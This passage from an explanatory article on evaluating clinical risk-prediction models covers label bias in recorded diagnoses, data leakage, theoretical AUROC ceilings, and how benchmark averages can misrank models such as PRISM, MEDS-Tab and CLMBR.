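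The larger problem is that diagnoses are not recorded at random. Among people with diabetes-range HbA1c, 99% of those tested for HbA1c in the previous year already had diabetes recorded, compared with 39% of the others. Part of this difference arises because people are monitored with HbA1c tests after diagnosis. Jeong and colleagues predicted which people in this group had a recorded diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.88, using inputs such as age, sex and recent contact with doctors. Models trained on recorded diagnoses can learn both the disease and these patterns of care.

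To measure the loss in performance, the researchers trained models on different labels with the same inputs, which excluded the enrolment blood tests. They tested the models only on people without a record, since screening is meant to find these people. The table gives the results for gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. "Cases found" is the number of people in the disease range per 1,000 tested, if a programme tests the 10% of people with the highest scores.

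| Condition | Training label | Cases found per 1,000 tested | AUROC for measured disease | AUROC for a record within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Recorded diagnosis | 15.2 | 0.606 | 0.664 |
| Diabetes | Blood test | 20.5 | 0.680 | 0.692 |
| Diabetes | New record within five years | 20.8 | 0.677 | 0.720 |
| Kidney function | Recorded diagnosis | 13.2 | 0.743 | 0.723 |
| Kidney function | Blood test | 17.1 | 0.818 | 0.727 |
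| Kidney function | New record within five years | 15.5 | 0.796 | 0.760 |
| Anaemia | Recorded diagnosis | 64.7 | 0.655 | 0.642 |
| Anaemia | Blood test | 91.6 | 0.710 | 0.634 |
| Anaemia | New record within five years | 67.7 | 0.628 | 0.696 |

Testing people at random would find about 7.5 cases of diabetes per 1,000. The model trained on recorded diagnoses doubles that to 15.2, and the model trained on blood tests reaches 20.5. A programme would therefore need about 66 tests to find each case with the first model and 49 with the second. For kidney function and anaemia, the models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% and 29% fewer cases than those trained on blood tests. Adding the people with abnormal blood tests to the recorded positives narrowed the gap for all three conditions.

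The anaemia rows also show that the label used for testing can change which model appears best. The model trained on new records has the highest AUROC for predicting a later record (0.696) but the lowest for measured anaemia (0.628). A researcher with only diagnosis codes would choose this model, and a screening programme using it would find 67.7 cases per 1,000 tests instead of 91.6. For diabetes, which doctors record faster, the choice matters much less.

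The improvement for diabetes comes almost entirely from non-white participants. Among those without a diabetes record, the model trained on blood tests selected 74% for testing, while the model trained on recorded diagnoses selected 26%. Among those who also had blood sugar in the diabetes range, the shares were 89% and 32%. The two models selected about the same share of white participants. Much of the gain in AUROC for diabetes may therefore come from ranking non-white participants above white participants. Jeong and colleagues add that South Asian and Black people can have a higher HbA1c at the same blood sugar level, which may explain part of the difference in measured disease.

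### Small leaks and legitimate uses

Some forms of leakage barely change AUROC. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) ran 600 paired comparisons on eight datasets, each time training the same model with and without a particular mistake. Two of the mistakes used the test data but not its labels. Rescaling all inputs with the mean and standard deviation of the full dataset, instead of the training data alone, changed AUROC by −0.0001 on average. Filling in missing values with medians from the full dataset changed it by −0.001. Neither effect was distinguishable from zero.

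Mistakes that exposed the test labels, or put test cases into the training data, did more harm:

- **Target encoding** replaces each category with the average outcome of its members. Including the test labels in those averages raised AUROC by 0.024. In a further experiment with logistic regression, the gain was 0.059 for categories with about two members and 0.006 for those with fifty.
- **Feature selection** with the test labels raised AUROC by 0.019.
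- **Duplicates** raised it by 0.015 when Sharma copied a fifth of the test cases into the training data.

These figures do not apply directly to EHRs. Most of Sharma's datasets are not medical, and some models already scored close to 1 without leakage, so they had little room to improve. The experiments also left out inputs recorded after the outcome and inputs that stand in for the label, which are the main risks in clinical records. The results still suggest that an audit should look first for inputs that reveal the outcome and give less attention to how means were calculated.

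A model may also be meant to recognise care already under way. A pharmacy deciding how much metformin to stock needs to count refills, and a manager planning tomorrow's beds benefits from notes about patients going home. Yang, Jiao and colleagues ask researchers to state the stage of care at which a model will be used and to test it with the information available then. An AUROC that includes refills is appropriate for the pharmacy, but a doctor deciding whether to start metformin needs one calculated among patients not yet taking it.

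## The limit set by the information in the record

Without leakage, even a model that made perfect use of the record would usually have an AUROC below 1. Even if it calculated every patient's risk correctly, it could not identify which of the patients with a 15% risk would have the event.

### The maximum attainable AUROC

Suppose that 1,000 patients have a 5% risk of an event, another 1,000 have a 15% risk, and a model scores each patient by their true risk. On average, 50 patients in the first group and 150 in the second will have the event, which gives 360,000 pairs of one patient with the event and one without (200 × 1,800). The patient with the event has the higher score in 142,500 pairs (150 × 950) and the lower score in 42,500 (50 × 850). The other 175,000 are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore (142,500 + 87,500) / 360,000, or 0.64, and no model can do better with the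 same information.

The maximum depends on how much risk varies between patients. Stern (2021), in *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models*, derives it as an integral over the distribution of true risks, which is equivalent to

Maximum AUROC = ½ + D / [4r̄(1 − r̄)],

where r̄ is the mean risk and D is the average difference in risk between two randomly chosen patients. In the example, two random patients differ by 0.10 half the time, so D is 0.05, r̄ is 0.10 and the maximum is again 0.64.

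The maximum AUROC depends on the mean risk as well as the spread. If risks are spread evenly from 0% to 2%, the maximum is 0.668, but if they are spread evenly from 49% to 51%, it is only 0.507. The maximum is higher in the first population because some patients have many times the risk of others, whereas everyone in the second has nearly the same risk.

Van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, simulated 100,000 people with known risks and let events occur at exactly those rates. Cook (2007), in *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction*, gives limits for populations like those in two studies of heart disease. The table combines their results:

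| Distribution of true risk | Mean risk | Maximum AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve around 50% | 50% | 0.67 |
| Even from 0% to 100% | 50% | 0.83 |
| Mostly close to 0% or 100% | 50% | 0.93 |
| One person in 100 above 40% | 10% | 0.76 |
| One person in 100 above 23% | 2.5% | 0.89 |

A perfect model for the first population would have an AUROC below 0.7, which the textbook scale calls "poor". An AUROC of 1 is possible only if every true risk is 0% or 100%. Cook points out that this can be the case in diagnosis, where the patient already has the disease or doesn't. But whether someone will have a heart attack in the next ten years is still partly a matter of chance.

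### Missing information or a poor model

A patient's "true risk" depends on what is known about the patient. Suppose a new blood test divides the patients with a 15% risk into two equal groups, one with a 5% risk and one with a 25% risk. Three quarters of all patients now have a 5% risk and one quarter have a 25% risk. The mean risk is still 10%, but the maximum AUROC rises from 0.64 to 0.71.

A model can therefore score poorly because the record lacks information or because the model fails to use it. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, separate these causes mathematically. For the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), the split is

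Brier score = miscalibration + discarded information + irreducible uncertainty.

Adjusting a model's predicted risks afterwards can reduce only miscalibration. To discard less information, a model must draw finer distinctions between patients. Irreducible uncertainty, which no model can remove using the existing data, can be lowered only with better data.

In one of their examples, half the patients have a 90% risk and half a 10% risk, but the model gives everyone 50%. The model is perfectly calibrated, because half of the patients have the event. Its Brier score of 0.25 consists of 0.16 from discarded information and 0.09 from irreducible uncertainty. Its AUROC is 0.5, although predicting each patient's true risk would give 0.9. If everyone's true risk were 50%, the same predictions would have the same AUROC, Brier score and calibration, and no model could improve on them.

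A low score alone therefore does not show its cause. For instance, PRISM's lower mean AUROC for musculoskeletal diagnoses than for circulatory ones could reflect either a lower limit or a larger shortfall. There is also no general way to recover the true risks from the data. *Beyond calibration* (2022), a study of how to put a lower bound on the information a model discards, describes this as impossible.

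For genetic prediction, researchers can estimate the limit without fitting a prediction model. *The Genetic Interpretation of Area under the ROC Curve in Genomic Profiling* (Wray, Yang and colleagues, 2010) calculates it from how common a disease is and how much more often it affects the siblings of patients. A perfect genetic score would reach an AUROC of about 0.79 for bladder cancer and 0.95 for coronary artery disease. A score with an AUROC of 0.79 would therefore be at the limit for bladder cancer, but would explain less than half of the genetic variation in risk for coronary artery disease. These limits are uncertain because the estimates of sibling risk are uncertain, and there is no comparable method for EHR data.

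### Estimating the limit from a model's predictions

In *Maximum attainable discrimination and the utilization of radiologic examinations*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) proposed calculating the limit to decide whether building more models was worthwhile. In *The Ceiling Is in the Channel*, Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues (2026) developed a method for modern clinical data. They call the limit a ceiling and the difference between it and a model's performance the learner gap.

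Their ceiling applies to balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rather than to AUROC. Any yes-or-no rule flags some set of possible records. The share of positives in that set is the sensitivity, and the share of negatives in it is 1 − specificity. The largest possible difference between these shares, over all sets, is the total-variation separation κ, so

Maximum balanced accuracy = ½(1 + κ).

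In the example with risks of 5% and 15%, flagging the higher-risk group selects 75% of positives and 47% of negatives, so κ is 0.28 and the ceiling is 0.64. The ceiling equals the maximum AUROC here only because there are two levels of risk. With more levels, the maximum AUROC is usually higher than the ceiling.

To estimate κ, the researchers use η, the probability that a patient with a given record is positive in a population with equal numbers of positives and negatives. In that population, κ is the average of |2η − 1|. A patient with η = 0.5 contributes nothing, and one with η = 0 or 1 contributes the maximum. The estimate has four steps:

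1. Divide the data into parts, keeping all records of the same patient together.
2. Train a model on all parts but one, giving positives and negatives equal total weight, and estimate η for the patients in the remaining part. Repeat until every patient has an estimate.
3. Average |2η − 1| separately over positives and negatives, and take the mean of the two averages as κ.
4. Calculate ½(1 + κ) and subtract the model's balanced accuracy to get the learner gap.

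This cross-fitting avoids the overconfident predictions that a model makes for patients in its own training data. The researchers also check for bias in two ways. In the permutation check, they shuffle the labels, which makes the true ceiling 0.5. An estimate above 0.5 then means that the model is fitting noise. For the underfit curve, they repeat the estimate with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training data. If the estimate is still rising at 100%, they treat it as a lower bound on the ceiling.

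### Readmission and two diabetes surveys

Chowdhury and colleagues applied the method to three datasets. The first, from the UCI repository, covers 99,343 hospital encounters of patients with diabetes, and the task is to predict readmission within 30 days. The second is BRFSS, a US telephone survey of 253,680 people, and the task is to identify those with diabetes. The third covers 10,219 adults in NHANES, and the task is to identify those with an HbA1c of at least 6.5%, without using any blood sugar measurements. Only the first task forecasts a later event. The table shows the results for gradient boosting:

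| Result | Readmission | BRFSS | NHANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.669 | 0.830 | 0.842 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.6223 | 0.7518 | 0.7541 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.6225 | 0.7522 | 0.7623 |
| Learner gap | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 0.0081 |
| Excess with shuffled labels | 0.0147 | 0.0045 | 0.0309 |
| Change from 75% to 100% of training data | +0.0029 | −0.0002 | +0.0021 |

The researchers conclude that AUROC on the readmission data stays near 0.67 because of the variables, not the algorithm. They recommend improving the model when the gap is large and the measurements when it is small.

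They also compared two kinds of input for the same people in NHANES. The questionnaire variables were age, sex, ethnicity, education, income, self-rated health, smoking and physical activity. The measured variables included body size, cholesterol, liver tests and blood counts.

| NHANES inputs | Estimated ceiling | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 0.711 | 0.709 | 0.771 |
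| Measured | 0.715 | 0.706 | 0.785 |
| Both | 0.762 | 0.754 | 0.842 |

The measured variables and the questionnaire had nearly the same ceiling on their own, so the measured variables were not clearly more informative. Combining them raised the ceiling by 0.047 over the better of the two. In the other datasets, combining two groups of variables raised it by about 0.025 each time.

The gains in balanced accuracy and AUROC are better evidence than the gain in the ceiling, because they come from comparing predictions with actual outcomes. They show that gradient boosting predicted better with both sets together than with either alone, but another model might have scored above 0.711 with the questionnaire.

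### Why a zero gap does not show that a model is optimal

The ceiling is estimated from the model's own probabilities, so for any calibrated model on balanced data, the estimate equals the model's own balanced accuracy, however much information the model discards. Suppose such a model gives a group of patients a probability of 0.7. Classifying them all as positive is correct 70% of the time, and the ceiling formula also gives ½(1 + |1.4 − 1|) = 0.7 for this group. The two values match at every other probability too.

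In the extreme case of the model that gives everyone 50%, the estimated ceiling and balanced accuracy are both 0.5 and the gap is zero, although the true ceiling is 0.9. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, found the same problem in estimates of the lowest possible error rate. In their example, two classes are perfectly separable, but calibrated probabilities of 0.5 for everyone lead to an estimated minimum error of 50% instead of zero. They prove that isotonic calibration fixes the estimate if the original probabilities rank the cases correctly. That result doesn't help here, because a model that ranked patients by their true risk would already have the maximum AUROC.

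Chowdhury and colleagues' results for logistic regression, a much simpler model, show the problem in real data:

| Dataset | Logistic regression: balanced accuracy | Its estimated ceiling | Gradient boosting: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.6016 | 0.6055 | 0.6223 |
| BRFSS | 0.7461 | 0.7481 | 0.7518 |
| NHANES | 0.7426 | 0.7461 | 0.7541 |

A small gap does not show that a model has reached the limit. Logistic regression has a gap of 0.004 or less in every dataset, but gradient boosting scored above logistic regression's apparent limit each time, using the same inputs. On NHANES, logistic regression performed worse than gradient boosting even though its gap was smaller (0.0035 versus 0.0081).

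The researchers anticipate the objection that small gaps might be automatic, and reply that other models had large ones, such as 0.193 for a neural network on NHANES. This shows that the gap is not always zero, but the network's gap probably has little to do with unused information. The network's AUROC was 0.8385, almost the same as gradient boosting's 0.8419, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.572. The paper's approximate conversion between the two measures gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.76 for that AUROC. The network therefore ranked people well but had a poor threshold. A large gap can reveal faulty probabilities or thresholds, but a model that discards information can still have a small gap.

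The underfit curve addresses part of the objection. It can show that a model needs more data, but not that the model cannot represent the relevant pattern. In one of the paper's simulations, the boundary between positives and negatives was circular, and logistic regression stayed below the known limit because it cannot represent a circle. More data would not have helped, so its curve could level off well below that limit.

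For readmission, the curve was still rising. The last quarter of the training data raised the estimate by 0.0029, more than ten times the learner gap. The paper therefore calls the ceiling a lower bound, but a lower bound cannot show that the model has little room to improve. The permutation check suggests that the estimate may instead be too high, since the excess with shuffled labels (0.0147) is also far larger than the gap. The ceiling's narrow 95% interval, 0.6213 to 0.6240, accounts only for sampling error and not for either of these biases.

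Using several models is a better safeguard, because different models may miss different patterns. The ceilings from four models span 0.009 on BRFSS and 0.020 on NHANES, but 0.055 on the readmission data (0.567 to 0.623). The case for a limit near the observed performance is therefore strongest for BRFSS, where the curve is also flat, although all four models could still share a weakness. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) reports a similar dependence on method in classifying emotions in text. Its measure of how the estimated limit compares with a classifier's error ranged from 0.38 to 1.03 across estimators. Chowdhury and colleagues recommend using several flexible models and state that their estimate does not prove that a model is optimal.

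### Stronger models and new measurements

Trying a stronger model on the same inputs can show that an earlier one fell short of the limit. On Pollet and McDermott's heparin task, for example, AUROC ranged from 0.550 for the weakest of twelve models to 0.859 for the best. The task would have looked almost unpredictable if they had tried only the weakest model. Apart from sampling error, the limit for this task is at least 0.859.

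If stronger models don't improve AUROC, that is weaker evidence of a limit, because an untried model might still do better. The evidence is more convincing if the models work in different ways and more training data doesn't help either. The inputs should also include everything the hospital could use. A limit found in the readmission dataset applies only to the variables in its table, and the hospitals' full records may contain more information.

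To test whether the record lacks information, researchers need to take new measurements on the same patients and keep the outcome and test set the same. Comparisons between studies are less reliable. Chowdhury and colleagues collected six comparisons in which models using only clinical data scored roughly 0.75 to 0.83, and models with additional data such as images or genes scored 0.83 to 0.90. The patients, outcomes and models also differed, so the extra data may not explain the whole difference.

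To raise the limit, a new variable must also contain information that the existing inputs do not. Kidney filtration rate calculated from creatinine, age and sex cannot raise the limit if those three are already inputs, but it can help a model that has not learned the formula. Researchers should therefore test strong models with and without the new variable.

Repeating an old measurement can sometimes raise the accuracy a model can reach. Suppose only 30% of the variation in a questionnaire score within the positive and negative groups reflects real differences between people. If perfect measurement would allow a balanced accuracy of 0.95, a single score allows 0.82 and the average of four allows 0.90. These figures follow from a formula by Chowdhury and colleagues, who did not test it on patients. The formula assumes bell-shaped scores and independent errors.

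Henches, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic risk score prediction accuracy convergence*, built genetic risk scores for six common conditions from 35 genetic studies of increasing size, using the same method each time. Larger studies improved the scores, but recent gains were much smaller than early ones. They then examined the DNA sequences of about 125,000 people to see what the usual data miss. Even after statistical methods had filled in unmeasured variants, the usual data captured on average only half of the variation in each sequenced variant. They conclude that covering more variants will be a key part of further improvement, and that larger studies alone may add little.

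## Comparing models by their average AUROC

Papers that introduce a model usually test it against others on many tasks, combine each model's scores into one number and call the model with the highest number the best. Changing the tasks, their weights or the information each model receives can change the ranking, even if the models stay the same.

### Averages, wins and threshold counts

The most common summary is the macro-average, the unweighted mean of the per-task AUROCs. It doesn't show which tasks a model predicts well or poorly. In Pollet and McDermott's comparison, MEDS-Tab-large and a neural network called MOTOR both average 0.9514 on the ten randomly generated MIMIC-IV tasks, but MOTOR has the higher AUROC on seven of them.

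With seven wins and three losses, MOTOR would come out ahead on a win count, the number of tasks on which one model beats another. But its wins average 0.0025 AUROC and its losses average 0.006. A win count leaves out the size of these differences, so a lead of 0.001, which is usually well within sampling error, counts as much as a lead of 0.10.

Some papers instead count the tasks on which a model's AUROC exceeds 0.80. This count rises by one when a model improves from 0.79 to 0.81 on a task, but doesn't change when it improves from 0.81 to 0.99. Shafiq and colleagues say they count only tasks whose whole 95% interval lies above 0.80, and they compare PRISM's 1,145 with 883 for UniPACT and 623 for MDS-ED's own model. Under that rule, the count also depends on the size of the test set, because more patients make the intervals narrower.

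PRISM's count looks too high for a rule that requires the whole interval to be above 0.80. By its classifier, 1,134 tasks (1,119 diagnoses and all 15 other tasks) have an AUROC of 0.80 or more, and fewer than that can meet the rule. PRISM's "Yes" probability gives somewhat different scores but nearly the same mean, so it is unlikely to explain the excess. The researchers probably counted tasks by AUROC alone. If the counts for the other two systems do follow the stricter rule, part of PRISM's lead comes from this difference in counting.

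### Task weights and overlapping codes

PRISM's overall average AUROC of 0.909 gives four groups of tasks equal weight. Weighting all 1,443 tasks equally gives 0.863. Shafiq and colleagues prefer the group method because 1,428 diagnoses would otherwise outweigh the 15 tasks about deterioration, intensive care and death, which matter most to patients.

This way of averaging is reasonable, but it gives each of the two intensive care tasks as much weight as 714 diagnoses. Death during the hospital stay counts as much as 204 diagnoses, although the test data include only about nine such deaths. If PRISM's AUROC on this task fell from 1.00 to 0.90, its overall average would fall by 0.0036.

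Many tasks also overlap. Everyone who dies within a day of arrival also dies within seven days and within a year. A patient coded as having type 2 diabetes with kidney complications also has type 2 diabetes, so a benchmark that scores both the general and the detailed code counts a model's success at recognising the same disease twice.

Overlap also makes an average less precise than the number of tasks suggests. If the sampling errors on any two of T tasks have the same variance and a correlation of ρ,

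Effective number of tasks = T / [1 + (T − 1)ρ].

With 1,428 tasks and a correlation of only 0.1 between tasks, the average is about as precise as an average of ten independent tasks. With a correlation of 0.01, it is about as precise as an average of 94 independent tasks. Pollet and McDermott limited the problem in their generated tasks by restricting how often a code or a category of event could recur.

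### Paired tests on the same patients

Two models tested on the same patients share the luck of the test set. If the positives happen to be easy to recognise, both models score higher, and much of the error cancels out when researchers subtract one AUROC from the other:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' errors. With 100 positives and 10,000 negatives, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of 0.024. If two such models are tested on the same patients and r is 0.8, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.015, compared with 0.034 if they are tested on separate groups. A lead of 0.04 is 2.6 standard errors in the first case and 1.2 in the second, so two models tested on the same patients can differ clearly even when their 95% intervals overlap.

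A paired bootstrap gives the same benefit without a formula, because researchers calculate both models' AUROCs on each redrawn set of patients and record the difference. Pollet and McDermott used 2,000 draws, with the same patients for every model and task within a dataset. They also redrew the ten tasks in each set, because ten other tasks would have given different averages. Retraining the models each time would have taken too much computation, so their intervals don't include variation between training runs.

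When Shafiq and colleagues replaced the similar training visits in PRISM's input with random ones, the group-weighted average fell by 0.0097. However, PRISM did better with the similar visits on 701 tasks and worse on 633, with 109 ties. A paired sign test gave p = 0.067, the probability of a split at least this uneven if better and worse results were equally likely.

They conclude that the benefit is concentrated in a subset of tasks. The weights may contribute too, since 15 tasks have three quarters of the weight in the average. The sign test assumes that the tasks are independent, but they overlap, so p = 0.067 probably overstates evidence that is already modest.

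### Twelve models on forty tasks

Pollet and McDermott rebuilt twelve models to rank them on the same patients and labels. They surveyed 49 existing models, chose five families arbitrarily and added several strong or recent competitors. A separate AI coding agent rebuilt each model, with the same template, tests and human review for each. In one test, a model had to learn an artificial rule in which a single code determined the label. The researchers did not consult the models' developers, so a low score may reflect a flawed reconstruction.

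The four AUROC columns each average ten tasks, and the last column averages all 40:

| Model | Method | MIMIC-IV generated | MIMIC-IV clinical | NWICU generated | NWICU clinical | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDS-Tab-large | Boosted trees, millions of inputs | 0.951 | 0.860 | 0.845 | 0.818 | 0.869 |
| MEDS-EIC-AR | Network pretrained to predict the next event | 0.944 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.797 | 0.849 |
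| MOTOR, fine-tuned | Network pretrained to predict when events will next occur | 0.951 | 0.832 | 0.798 | 0.723 | 0.826 |
| MEDS-EIC-AR, no pretraining | Same network, trained only on each task | 0.930 | 0.812 | 0.774 | 0.741 | 0.814 |
| MOTOR, linear probe | MOTOR left unchanged, with a simple classifier on top | 0.942 | 0.808 | 0.782 | 0.717 | 0.812 |
| ICU-XGBoost | Boosted trees, small set of chosen inputs | 0.904 | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.759 | 0.804 |
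| RETAIN | Network from 2016 | 0.925 | 0.759 | 0.806 | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| DuETT | Network from 2023 | 0.910 | 0.779 | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.799 |
| MEDS-Tab-tiny | Boosted trees, smaller version | 0.888 | 0.763 | 0.726 | 0.719 | 0.774 |
| TECO | Network from 2025 | 0.875 | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.661 | 0.737 |
| MEDS-Tab-LR | Logistic regression, same inputs as MEDS-Tab-large | 0.830 | 0.689 | 0.711 | 0.595 | 0.706 |
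| BEHRT | Network from 2019, mainly uses diagnoses | 0.609 | 0.605 | 0.574 | 0.563 | 0.588 |

The twelve models form 66 pairs. For any two columns, Pollet and McDermott counted the pairs in which the same model scored higher in both. Agreement ranged from 76% to 92%, compared with an average of 50% for random rankings. It was highest between the generated tasks of the two datasets (92%) and almost as high between the generated and clinical tasks on MIMIC-IV (91%). They conclude that random tasks, which need no clinical expertise, can serve as a first test of which models work better.

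The evidence for that conclusion is weaker on NWICU, where the generated and clinical tasks agree on 76% of pairs of models. Most of that agreement comes from the best model and the worst ones, which the generated tasks can identify, but they don't predict the clinical order of the models in between. Seven models rank between third and ninth on both sets of tasks, and only 6 of the 21 pairs among them keep their order. RETAIN falls from third on the generated tasks to ninth on the clinical ones, while ICU-XGBoost rises from eighth to third.

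#### Reversals on individual tasks

Pollet and McDermott also counted reversals, in which the model with the lower average AUROC for a set of tasks has the higher AUROC on one task in that set. Reversals made up 8.3% of comparisons on the generated tasks in MIMIC-IV and 10.9% in NWICU, compared with 15.2% and 16.7% on the clinical tasks. Chance may explain part of the difference, since the clinical tasks could have fewer positives.

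Some reversals are far too large to be chance. BEHRT has the lowest average AUROC in every column and averages only 0.605 on the clinical tasks. But for death within 90 days of leaving hospital, it scored 0.907 on MIMIC-IV, compared with 0.839 for ICU-XGBoost, in a test with 2,755 deaths. Models make this prediction at discharge, when the diagnoses from the stay may already be in the data, and BEHRT relies on diagnoses.

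#### Dividing the variance

To measure how much the choice of model matters, the researchers split each score into parts:

AUROC = overall mean + model effect + task effect + interaction

The model effect is how far a model's average AUROC is above or below the overall mean, and the task effect is the same difference for a task's average. The interaction is the part of a result that the overall mean and these two effects don't account for, as with BEHRT's unusually good result on death after discharge.

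| Tasks | Model | Task | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV generated | 78.2% | 13.6% | 8.2% |
| MIMIC-IV clinical | 51.0% | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| NWICU generated | 62.3% | 28.7% | 9.0% |
| NWICU clinical | 66.0% | 9.6% | 24.4% |

The model shares are large partly because the comparison includes some very weak models. Without BEHRT, the model share on the generated MIMIC-IV tasks falls from 78% to 34%, and the task share rises from 14% to 47%. The choice among competent models therefore matters much less than it appears to in the table.

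The interaction shares also contain sampling error, because each model has only one score per task. Pollet and McDermott looked for evidence of a real interaction in six clinical tasks that exist in both datasets. They used Kendall's τ to compare the models' rankings on two tasks at a time; τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.60 when they matched each task with its counterpart, such as readmission with readmission, and 0.44 when they mismatched the same six tasks (p = 0.019). Over all mismatched pairs of tasks in the study, however, the average was 0.55, and the difference between 0.60 and 0.55 could easily be chance.

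#### Why boosted trees came first

MEDS-Tab-large had the highest AUROC on 29 of the 40 tasks. It uses XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting that researchers have applied to health records for years, but its input is unusual. The model summarises every code in the record in several ways and over several time periods, which produces about 6.0 million inputs per patient on MIMIC-IV and 1.1 million on NWICU, most of them empty for any one patient.

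Both the trees and the wide input contribute to MEDS-Tab-large's average AUROC. ICU-XGBoost uses the same tree method with a small set of inputs chosen for clinical relevance, and its average is 0.065 lower than MEDS-Tab-large's. Logistic regression on the same wide input as MEDS-Tab-large averages 0.163 lower.

On eight generated MIMIC-IV tasks for which the researchers could verify the computing time, the top-ranked model, MEDS-Tab-large, took 28 hours per task, including its share of the preparation. MEDS-EIC-AR took two hours, and its average AUROC was 0.009 lower. ICU-XGBoost took about 11 seconds, and its average was 0.042 lower than that of MEDS-Tab-large. The models did not all run on the same hardware, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain such large differences in time.

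### EHRSHOT: outcomes and new diagnoses

A second benchmark, *EHRSHOT*, shows that the ranking can depend on the type of task. Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) released the records of 6,739 Stanford Medicine patients, 15 prediction tasks, and CLMBR, a neural network trained on the records of 2.57 million patients to predict the next code. For each task, they left the network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output. Their other models received the number of times each code appeared in the record.

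Pang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CEHR-XGPT*, give the results for nine of the tasks:

| Task | Positive test labels | CLMBR | Logistic regression on counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 85 | 0.848 | 0.701 |
| Long hospital stay | 552 | 0.814 | 0.704 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 260 | 0.810 | 0.751 |
| **Mean, patient outcomes** | | **0.824** | **0.719** |
| Heart attack | 144 | 0.729 | 0.678 |
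| Coeliac disease | 21 | 0.557 | 0.758 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 56 | 0.813 | 0.856 |
| High blood pressure | 160 | 0.718 | 0.689 |
| Lupus | 20 | 0.747 | 0.793 |
| High blood lipids | 172 | 0.675 | 0.720 |
| **Mean, new diagnoses** | | **0.707** | **0.749** |

CLMBR leads by an average AUROC of 0.105 on patient outcome tasks and trails by 0.042 on new diagnosis tasks. Its overall lead is 0.031 if the two groups are weighted equally, but only 0.007 if the nine tasks are weighted equally.

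Most of logistic regression's lead over CLMBR in average AUROC on new diagnoses comes from coeliac disease. Without that task, the lead shrinks from 0.042 to 0.011. The task's 21 positive labels belong to only 13 patients, so each model's AUROC on it has a standard error of about 0.08.

CLMBR's lead over boosted trees on outcomes disappears when the trees use more than counts. In *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025) also gave the trees test values and the timing of events. The trees' mean AUROC on outcomes rose from 0.774 in the original benchmark to 0.824, level with CLMBR. On new diagnoses, it rose from 0.719 to 0.758, well above CLMBR's 0.707.

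The ranking of models also depends on the number of training examples. Wornow and colleagues found that CLMBR beat boosted trees in every group of tasks when both had at most 64 positive and 64 negative examples. With more examples, the trees did better on new diagnoses. They suggest that learning to predict the next code prepares a model poorly for predicting diagnoses over the next year, and that some diagnoses may be predictable from a few codes, a pattern that trees can learn directly.

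Pollet and McDermott found some support for the idea about horizons. MOTOR, which was trained to predict when events will next occur, improved relative to the next-event model MEDS-EIC-AR as horizons lengthened. The pattern was clear on NWICU (rank correlation 0.80) but weaker and not statistically significant on MIMIC-IV (0.48).

Two models with the same average AUROC can still perform differently on individual tasks. Hegselmann and colleagues also turned each patient's record into a list of plain-text descriptions and fed it to Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general-purpose language model that converts text into vectors. This model and CLMBR both averaged 0.769 over EHRSHOT's four groups of tasks. Of the 15 individual tasks, Qwen3 was statistically significantly better on three (low platelets, low sodium and high potassium) and CLMBR on two (anaemia and low blood sugar), all of which involved predicting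 abnormal blood tests. There was no clear difference on the other ten.

A small lead in average AUROC is weak evidence that one model is better than another. Pang and colleagues report that their own model, CEHR-XGPT, has the best mean AUROC for new diagnoses, at 0.759 against 0.756 for MOTOR. But the margin of error on its AUROC for coeliac disease is ±0.058, which by itself could shift the mean by 0.01, more than the 0.003 lead.

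### Giving every model the same information

PRISM's lead on its benchmark depended on the extra 96 hours of history. When Shafiq and colleagues retrained it without that history, its average fell from 0.909 to 0.8895, just behind UniPACT's 0.8937. This difference of 0.004 does not prove that UniPACT is better, because PRISM's average varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.003, and its score without the history comes from a single run. A hospital that has the earlier measurements would still benefit from using them, but PRISM's higher score with them is not evidence that its design makes better use of the same data.

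Giving both models the same inputs is not enough for a useful comparison if the competitor is weak. Shafiq and colleagues also gave all of PRISM's inputs to a small neural network, which scored 0.765, or 0.144 less than PRISM. MDS-ED's own model scored 0.889 with less information, so the small network was evidently far from the best use of the data. We can therefore learn little from the 0.144 gap about which part of PRISM's design helps.

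Models can also differ in how much of the same record they can use. When Hegselmann and colleagues tested models on UK Biobank, only 7,969 of its 50,702 codes (16%) were in CLMBR's vocabulary, while Qwen3 could process a description of every code. Qwen3 was significantly better than CLMBR on six of 25 tasks and worse on none. When the researchers restricted Qwen3 to the codes in CLMBR's vocabulary, it was better on only two. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from the additional codes.

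### Ties between simulated futures

Models that estimate risk by simulation, like Comet, are also at a disadvantage because low-risk patients often tie at an estimated risk of zero. How much these ties lower AUROC depends on the patients' risks and the number of simulated futures.

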